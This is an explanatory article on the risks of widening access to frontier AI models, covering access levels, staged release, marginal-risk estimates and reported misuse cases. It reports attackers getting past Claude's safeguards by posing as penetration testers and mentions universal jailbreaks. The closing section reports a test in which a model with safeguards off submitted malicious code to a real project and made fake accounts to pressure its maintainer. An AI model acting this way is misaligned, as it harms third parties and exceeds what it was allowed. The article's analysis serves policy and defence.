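# Risks of widening access to frontier AI models, and ways to reduce them

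## What access to a frontier model means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Access to a model covers who may use it, how far they may look inside it or change it, and what conditions they must accept in return. Each company decides these terms for its own models. Access ranges from typing a question into a free chatbot to keeping a complete copy of the model on one's own computers. Wider access lets more people benefit from a model, but it can also help people who intend harm, let rivals copy the model's capabilities, and give thieves more ways to reach the model itself.

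### The basic terms

A frontier model is built around a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes by repeatedly computing which token should come next, using a very long list of learned numbers called weights, or parameters. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. In *Structured Access*, a chapter written at the University of Oxford, Toby Shevlane (2022) stresses that weights are both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share them, and can also run them on the right computer to finish an essay or sort social media posts.

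Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests to a model on the provider's servers through an app, a website or an API, which is an interface that lets outside software send requests and receive answers. A firm that builds a tutoring product on another company's model would normally use the API. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can record, limit or refuse it.

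Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A hospital might collect a few thousand medical letters, each with the kind of summary its doctors want, and training on these examples would adjust the model's weights until it wrote similar summaries. People who hold the weights can do this themselves. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer sends the examples, the provider runs the training on its own servers, and the customer can use the altered model without receiving a copy.

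Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, so the probabilities are roughly 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. A chat user sees only the token that the system picks, and would have to ask the same question many times to estimate that the second token had a probability of about 0.26. Someone with access to the probabilities can read that number directly. APIs that offer this information usually give the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities.

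Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A provider may show it in full, show a summary or hide it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that seeing this reasoning can help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming.

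### Who, how deep, and on what terms

To call access "broad" says little until one has asked three separate questions about it.

Access to a frontier model varies partly by who gets it. A company may give access to the general public, paying customers, organisations it has approved, or a single team of testers. Companies also exclude people by age or country.

Access also varies in depth, which Charnock and colleagues divide into three levels. They use the terms "activations", which are the numbers a model computes internally while it handles a request, and "gradients", which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result.

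| Depth | What the person can see | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Only the request |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as logits, log-probabilities or certain activations | The model's behaviour, by fine-tuning on chosen data, and the rule that picks tokens |
| White-box | All activations, gradients and logits | Internal states directly, and the goal that fine-tuning works towards |

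The borders are not fixed. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives a more modest example of grey-box access, an interface that returns an answer along with its probability. Few closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's servers, offer even that. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), some providers return the probability of the text the model wrote. But no known closed model since GPT-3 (2020) and Jurassic-1 (2021) lets users look up the probability of a token they choose, and none exposes its internal states.

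The terms of access include the price, any identity checks, whether the provider monitors use, and whether it can take the access away. Closed models are not always more expensive to use than open ones. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared leading models as of early 2025. Anthropic then charged $3 for every million tokens sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $15 for every million it generated. Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own machines required at least eight data-centre chips, which together cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. An API also lets the provider check who its users are, limit how much they use the model, and block them at any time. But users may not want a company to watch what they type, and the model behind the interface may change without notice.

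The depth of access and the terms of access can vary independently. A company can offer white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers, so a researcher can study the model's internals without having a copy of the model. A person with black-box access may be using a version of the model that has no safeguards.

### Four kinds of broad access

Access to ChatGPT is broad but shallow. OpenAI told reporters that more than 1.2 billion people use it each week and that over 100 million of them pay, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). These users see the model's answers, but the safeguards stay on and OpenAI can close their accounts.

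A fine-tuning service reaches fewer people but lets them do more. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one in which customers bring their own data and measure of success and train a model with a few lines of code. *Beyond Release* notes that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm. Providers can also end this kind of access. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost the option on May 7, 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new training job from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

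With outside evaluators the numbers shrink to a few people, and the access is broad in another sense. A company that wants to know what its model could do in the worst case may give a testing team a "helpful-only" version, one that never went through the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It may also switch off the classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the team sees only what goes in and what comes out. All the same, they warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, which an ordinary subscriber with the safeguards on would find harder. Non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and logs of activity are among the protections they suggest. (They also combine depth of access with information and time into three levels,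 AL1 to AL3, for describing what evaluators receive.)

Downloadable weights give broad access in nearly every respect. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, published its own model in July 2026, and *Inkling* (2026) announces the full weights "so that people can make it their own". Anyone may download them, inspect everything inside, and use the model without going through a provider. Hardware still limits access. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so even at one byte each the file takes up nearly a terabyte, more than twelve chips with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold. Many people could not run such a model at home, though they can rent the machines.

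### From staged release to degrees of access

The modern argument over access began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to publish the largest version. The model was tiny by present standards but could write coherent paragraphs. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI instead chose a staged release, publishing versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters over nine months. The pauses were meant to leave time to study each version before the next one went out. Meanwhile, four research organisations got early access to the larger versions, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, to study topics such as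 extremist use and the detection of machine-written text.

OpenAI monitored public forums during those months and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had built anything with the model. This gave it some reassurance, though it conceded that it could not see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing. It also acknowledged that holding back the largest model could not work for long because others could rebuild it from the published description, as students at two universities had already done. Another weakness of staged release is that a model's weights can leak before the developer plans to publish them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

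Shevlane also objected to the GPT-2 approach because model size is a crude control. A smaller model is worse at everything, beneficial and harmful tasks alike. Withholding some other piece of the software works no better. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not use it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete system. Shevlane concluded that, for software of this kind, no level of disclosure allows only beneficial uses. Once people have the information, they can also pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back.

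His alternative, structured access, is to let people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. He compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer who does not want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medicine from the training data, or simply vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing these limits by altering the model or building their own version. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Applicants needed approval, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, banned (such as spam) or judged case by case. The company could watch for violations and revoke access.

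Debate over the following years was often about whether a model should be "open or closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* replaced these two categories with a scale, and *Beyond Release* later separated release from access. Release is whether a company makes something available, while access also depends on the money and hardware people need, how much skill the software demands, and whether the model works well in their language. A university laboratory may be unable to use a model whose weights are free, and a simple chat window can let a criminal use a model they could never have installed. This approach suits the risks better than "open or closed" did, because each risk depends on different features of how a model is released and accessed.

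### Why people want wider access

The most obvious reason to widen access is that the models are useful. Even GPT-2, within months of its release, was helping programmers complete code and writers correct their grammar. Scientists who want to explain why a model behaves as it does need to see its probabilities and internal states, which open weights provide and closed models mostly do not. Outside testers can catch dangerous abilities that a company's own staff have missed, and the public has more reason to believe a safety claim when someone without a stake in it has checked it. Access also matters for defence. Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* describes a common hope in AI policy that defenders will have capable models before attackers do and that firms everywhere will compete with the same tools. He thinks events have undermined this hope and that access to the best models will become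 scarce and selective. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos is consistent with this. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* describes the model as going only to Anthropic's staff, a small set of customers and later some partners for defensive work. If only a few companies decide who may use the most capable systems, those companies hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

Shevlane takes the worry about power seriously but doubts that distributing the technology would solve it. He argues that people who download a model can use it freely but gain no say over how others use it. Making a tool available to everyone also does not always help the weak most. For example, police would still be the ones making arrests if every shop sold handcuffs, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software on their bosses. He proposes putting decisions about access under government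 rules or independent bodies. This would address the worry only where such bodies exist and are trustworthy, and it would not help a researcher who needs to study a model's internals when its owner will not share them.

### Three different risks

Misuse means getting a model to help with something harmful, such as writing malicious software. The model stays on the provider's servers and under the provider's rules, so a provider that notices the misuse can refuse the next request, close the account or strengthen the filters for everyone. The danger depends a good deal on who has access and whether the safeguards are switched on.

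A rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting a large number of its ordinary answers and training another model to produce similar ones, a technique known as distillation. Each request may be harmless on its own, which makes the practice hard to tell apart from heavy legitimate use. The provider still has its weights, but a second model now has some of the same abilities, and the provider has no say over who uses it or whether it refuses anything. Limiting how much each customer can ask slows distillation. Deeper access can give more away. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design.

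An intruder or insider can steal a model's weights by copying the file out of a protected system, which security specialists call exfiltration. Whoever receives the file has the full model, without the losses that come from imitating it. They can fine-tune away its refusals and run it unobserved, and the developer can't stop them by blocking accounts. The risk of theft depends on how many people and machines can reach the weights, so the weights of a chatbot with a billion users need not be easier to steal than those of one with a thousand, as long as the file stays well guarded.

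In misuse, the provider still controls the model but fails to prevent someone from using it harmfully. In copying and theft, someone else controls an imitation of the model or the model itself, so the provider can't see or stop any misuse that follows. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up this control by choice.

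## When wider access adds to misuse

The case for limiting access in order to prevent misuse rests on five premises:

1. Some people who would use a frontier model intend serious harm.
2. Wider access puts the model within reach of more of them.
3. Safeguards fail to stop some of those people.
4. The model helps them more than the tools they already have.
5. Society does not adapt fast enough to cancel out the extra danger.

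If any of these premises is false for a given model and kind of harm, giving more people access to the model adds little or no misuse of that kind. The premises can all hold for one kind of harm but not for another, so people who call a model "too dangerous to release" in general usually haven't checked them for each kind.

### Intent, reach and safeguards

Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) explains why biological attacks have been so rare. Many terrorists want attention for a cause more than the highest possible death toll, an infectious disease could also kill people on their own side, and bombs are much simpler. He estimates that in a given year about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a virus as a weapon, compared with 0.03 in every million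 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Even a rate this low matters when a model has hundreds of millions of users, and public records probably miss some attempts. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year have such intentions. There is little doubt that many people intend to commit fraud.

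Doubling the number of users does not necessarily double the number of dangerous ones. If determined attackers signed up early under false names, or already use another company's model, the people who arrive later are mostly harmless. But *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that malicious use would grow along with ordinary use. Criminals and terrorists use electricity and computer networks because, at some point, a general-purpose technology becomes easier to use than to avoid. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also points out that someone planning an attack may not know which model would help most, and may simply pick a famous one.

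Safeguards can work without being perfect. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat them as a delay. If getting around the refusals takes a novice longer than the model's help would save, access is no use to the novice. But once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any forbidden question, other users no longer have to spend that time. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit after such a jailbreak appeared. A company that had committed to repairing its safeguards or restricting access within one month would have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues concede that such a commitment would not help against harms that a person could carry out in a few days.

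### Added uplift and marginal risk

Added uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing harm, compared with the next best tools they could get. If someone would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine and textbooks and 3% of the time with the model, the added uplift is one percentage point. A model can answer dangerous questions well and still provide no added uplift, if the same answers are easy to find elsewhere or if the hard part of the task is something other than getting information.

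A related term, marginal risk, describes the effect on society as a whole. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use it for the extra risk that open-weight models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Marginal risk depends on added uplift, but also on how many people try and how well others can defend themselves. To assess it, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps:

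- name the threat and the people behind it
- establish how much of the harm happens already
- describe the existing defences
- look for evidence that the model adds to the harm
- judge how easily defences could improve
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had made misuse worse.

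Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and the tuned model took little skill to use and could run on a phone or laptop. Their judgement about software flaws relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which looks much less safe an assumption now than in early 2024.

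Wider access does not cause every harm done with AI. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks someone out of their savings. The fraudster might have written an equally good email alone, used a different model, or already had an account before the company opened the service to everyone. In any of these cases, the victim would have lost the money even if the company had not widened access. A count of incidents involving AI is therefore not enough to show how much harm a decision to widen access caused.

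In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm AISLE had shown that free, downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Mythos found. But AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only those pieces of code, whereas Mythos appears to have searched entire programs. A researcher at another security firm told Nolan that smaller models might match Mythos if used by people with more skill and better tools. If so, Mythos offered a modest uplift to an expert team and a large one to a beginner, so a single figure can't describe its uplift for both.

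### Whether society adapts in time

Defenders can use new models too, and this is the main reason to doubt that wider access leaves the world less safe. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that limits on capabilities become harder to maintain as ever smaller groups learn to train advanced systems, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. It concludes that society also needs ways to block attacks and reduce their damage. It warns that society will not adapt enough by default, and that doing so will take foresight and considerable investment.

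The main question is then when attackers and defenders get access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare releasing the newest model to both sides at once with releasing it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In its results, welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' models, not on how capable those models are. This favours a head start for defenders over a permanent restriction, but leaves open who should count as a defender. Some security experts told Nolan that the world would be safer if everyone who maintains software could use Mythos, instead of only the partners Anthropic had chosen.

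In biology, some of the most useful defences have little to do with the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if frontier models also had to stay closed, companies had protections against jailbreaks, and the law required firms that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The specialists evidently thought adaptation could work, but the lower forecast assumes laws that governments would first have to pass and enforce.

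### A rough estimate

Most of the argument fits into one line of arithmetic:

extra harmful events = new users × share intending harm × share not stopped × rise in the chance of success

The added uplift is the rise in the chance of success. Better defences in society reduce it, because they make attempts fail with or without the model. The numbers below are invented to show how the parts combine.

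| Invented case | New users | Intending harm | Not stopped | Chance of success | Extra events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10% | rises from 1% to 3% | 0.02 |
| Public release when a free rival exists | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10% | rises from 2.5% to 3% | 0.005 |
| Vetted users, no safeguards | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100% | rises from 1% to 3% | 0.0002 |

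With the public release, ten of the ten million users intend harm. Safeguards stop nine of them. The model raises the remaining person's chance of success from 1% to 3%, which adds an expected 0.02 harmful events, or one for every fifty such releases. If a freely available rival model already gives that person a 2.5% chance, the new model adds only half a percentage point, and the estimate drops to 0.005.

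The vetted programme produces a hundredth as many extra events as the public release, even though nothing stops its users from misusing the model, because it has so few users. That result depends on who applies. If one applicant in 10,000 intended harm, perhaps because unrestricted models attract such people, the vetted programme would also produce 0.02 extra events. The identity and purpose checks have to keep that share down.

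Righetti's report estimates how much AI could add to the risk of epidemics started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five people. He multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being caught, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the outbreak spreads, and the likely deaths. He assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. With no further countermeasures, the number of people who could carry out such an attack rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by about 12,000 a year.

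He also doubles the share of less expert people who would try, in line with his point that people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable. The one-line estimate leaves out this increase in attempts because it assumes that a better tool changes only how often people succeed.

### Where the estimate breaks

For very rare catastrophes, the uncertainty is greater than most of the differences one would want to measure. Righetti's 1.0% estimate has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, and he notes that there is too little historical data to tell a one-in-100-year event from a one-in-10,000-year event. New evidence can help a little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's answers,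 though agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The estimate also counts events without weighing their severity, so a fiftieth of a burglary counts the same as a fiftieth of a pandemic. Percentage increases also hide the scale of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

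Attackers who share methods cause a different problem. The multiplication treats each person's attempt to get past the safeguards as independent, and Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model. But a published jailbreak helps all ten of the dangerous users in the invented public release at once, raising the share not stopped from 10% to 100% and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.2. Even a one-in-ten chance of this would raise the average to 0.038, almost double the original estimate. A provider that tests its safeguards only once, before release, will miss jailbreaks published later.

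The estimate fails in the opposite way for fraud, because the harm is common and each offender repeats it. The total harm depends on how many victims each offender reaches, and AI can raise that number by saving offenders time, even if it doesn't make their messages more convincing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 of the ten million users is a fraudster, that safeguards stop 90% of them, and that each of the remaining 1,000 goes from 100 victims a year to 150. The result is 50,000 extra victims a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes an approach better suited to such crimes, building separate models for particular attackers and targets, such as ransomware against small firms. It compares the risk without AI to the risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it.

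### Many small steps

A series of releases can increase risk a lot even if each adds little to the one before. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% without AI, and four models in a row each raise it by half a percentage point. With the other invented numbers unchanged, each release adds 0.005 events compared with the previous one. A company with a limit of 0.01 would approve all four if it compared each model only with the one before, even though together they add 0.02 events, twice the limit.

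*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline compares a new model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Both are useful, because a company needs the post-AI baseline to see what its own decision changes, while everyone else needs the pre-AI baseline to see how much risk has built up.

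Companies have an interest in the more lenient comparison. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its safeguards in such a case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small, and that it would then press the US government to regulate.

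The reasoning has some merit, since a safeguard that attackers can avoid by switching to another model costs money and protects few people. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can measure a rival's abilities and safeguards well enough to rely on this reasoning. Attackers may also find switching difficult, or combine two models with different strengths. And if every developer follows the rule, the least careful one sets the standard. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause disease. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

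The essay *marginal risk is bs* makes a blunter attack, arguing that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month add 10% between them. One commenter objected that risks overlap, giving an example in which two reckless developers create an 86% chance of catastrophe and a third adds less than three points, raising it to 89%. The essay's author accepted the correction, but the example still supports the essay's main complaint, because each of the three developers could truthfully call its own contribution small even though the total risk was 89%.

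Other industries limit total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some rules also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. This prevents risk from rising, unlike a rule that permits every small increase.

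### Matching limits to irreversibility and evidence

One response is to set stricter limits when a company could not undo its decision and when the evidence of danger is stronger. A provider can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, so it makes sense to require more evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a chat service. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes approving an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, a practice it calls a "slippery slope".

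*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes stricter checks for more capable models. Open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while models far behind would need only light checks. The paper accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that people can already get cheaply, but cautions that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm may follow.

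It is hard to decide what evidence should justify restricting access. If regulators wait until someone has caused harm, they will act too late to prevent an epidemic or retrieve published weights. If they rely on tests, the tests must predict real behaviour, but according to the same framework, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) suggests considering the harm as well as the evidence, because restrictions are easier to justify where later defences are weak, the damage would be large and the measure is narrowly targeted. Nuclear weapons fit that description, but phishing fits it poorly, since email filters already catch many phishing messages no matter who or what wrote them.

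Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits, or count what people lose when a company withholds a model. Some of those losses are irreversible too. For example, criminals might attack a hospital through a software flaw that the hospital could have found first with the withheld model. Giving the hospital access later would not undo the attack.

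## What recorded misuse and controlled trials show

Evidence about misuse of frontier models comes mainly from cases published by AI companies and security firms, in which criminals or spies used a model, and from trials in which researchers give some people a model and others only the internet. The published cases involve people who meant harm, but nobody can say how those people would have done without the model. Trials can estimate how much a model helps, but their participants are volunteers who don't want to hurt anyone. Most published cases concern hacking, fraud and propaganda, while the largest trials concern biology, so one source rarely provides the evidence missing from the other.

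### Two early cases of AI agents in attacks

The best-known criminal case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations within about a month and then extort them. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, under little supervision.) The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) says that Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand and wrote the alarming notes that appeared on victims' screens.

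The hacker needed no special access, because Claude Code is a commercial product. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview summarised by OODA Loop that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. He was speaking of sophisticated attackers, so the case is better evidence that AI saves capable criminals time than that it lets beginners commit such crimes.

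Anthropic published a second case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the report. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing a client's defences.

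That percentage measures labour, not how much more the attackers could do with Claude. A state agency has trained staff and could have attacked some of the same targets without Claude, perhaps more slowly. The pretext matters more for decisions about access. Security firms do run such tests, so a model that only reads the conversation has trouble telling an honest tester from a spy. Checking the customer's identity might have helped.

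Anthropic finds cases like these through automated detection tools, enforcement staff, tips from intelligence partners, and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then review the activity and ban the accounts.

### Attackers with stolen access

By the following year, the attackers were more varied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

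One of the groups spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reports tying the group to Russian intelligence. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and reworked the malware when they had. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and used agents to search for unknown software flaws while the operators were away. In one month the agents found more than a dozen possible flaws. Two of the operators were undergraduates, though one had interned at a security company.

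Several attackers used other people's access. An API key is a secret code that identifies a paying customer to the provider, and a thief can use it to send requests at the customer's expense. People linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A third attacker targeted roughly thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the keys came from customers' systems, not its own.

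Stolen API keys undermine any rule that depends on knowing the customer. A provider can vet an account holder properly and still serve a thief, whose requests are mixed in with the customer's legitimate ones.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in this period, and it credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the harm the model can do. Anthropic may be right, but it had also limited who could use Mythos, people had less time to misuse the newer models, and the finding covers only misuse Anthropic detected.

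Anthropic also says that its published cases are unusual. It analyzed a wider sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the ability to coordinate AI agents, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes the more dangerous attackers. The sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection.

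### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI's cases are mostly less dramatic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. According to the accompanying post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people in these cases typically combined a model with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and some used different companies' models for different parts of the job. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and less error-prone.

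Banning an account may achieve little in such cases. A scammer who already uses two companies' models can carry on with the second.

Google can see a different part of the problem because it runs both the Gemini models and Mandiant, a business that investigates break-ins for the victims. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software more quickly. In May, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google may have found the exploit before the attacker could use it widely.

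On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believes to be the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of several agents that studied newly published security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked websites that had not yet installed them. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education sites. People had still built the system and given it access to models. Google's analysts inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, and identified the targets from stolen data on a server the attackers had used.

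The system could use both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines, so a provider that closed the attackers' accounts would have removed only some of their tools.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws they found with AI, and better detection would also raise it. More activity also doesn't always mean more danger. The makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, fixed two flaws on October 21, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

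### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found that the hackers spent months on preparation that included sham job interviews, and that they hijacked an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, which The Jerusalem Post published that month, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element of the attack. He said none of the other steps required AI.

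A tally of attacks involving AI would include this one. But if Segal is right, the thieves did not need their own frontier model, so stricter rules about who may open an account would not have stopped them. Wider use of AI still contributed, because the company lost control of an AI tool it had installed. An estimate of misuse that counts only new users who intend harm would omit cases like this, where the new user was the victim.

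### How far to trust the companies' reports

A provider sees only its own customers, and OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that it was "only one part" of a larger picture. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no records with any provider. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Publishing a frightening case can make a company look vigilant, support its arguments for regulation, or help it sell security services, but the company may never publish an embarrassing one.

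Outsiders can sometimes confirm parts of these cases. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own report on one of the methods the Russian-linked group had used. The report supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but only Anthropic has the conversations that show how much Claude did. The bigger weakness is that no company reports what similar attackers achieved without AI over the same months. The cases are good evidence that people misuse models and that agents can now do much of the work, but they give no reliable figure for how much extra harm results.

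### Testing hacking ability without criminals

Official testers can examine a model directly instead of waiting for someone to misuse it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking test with Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, and says no harm resulted.

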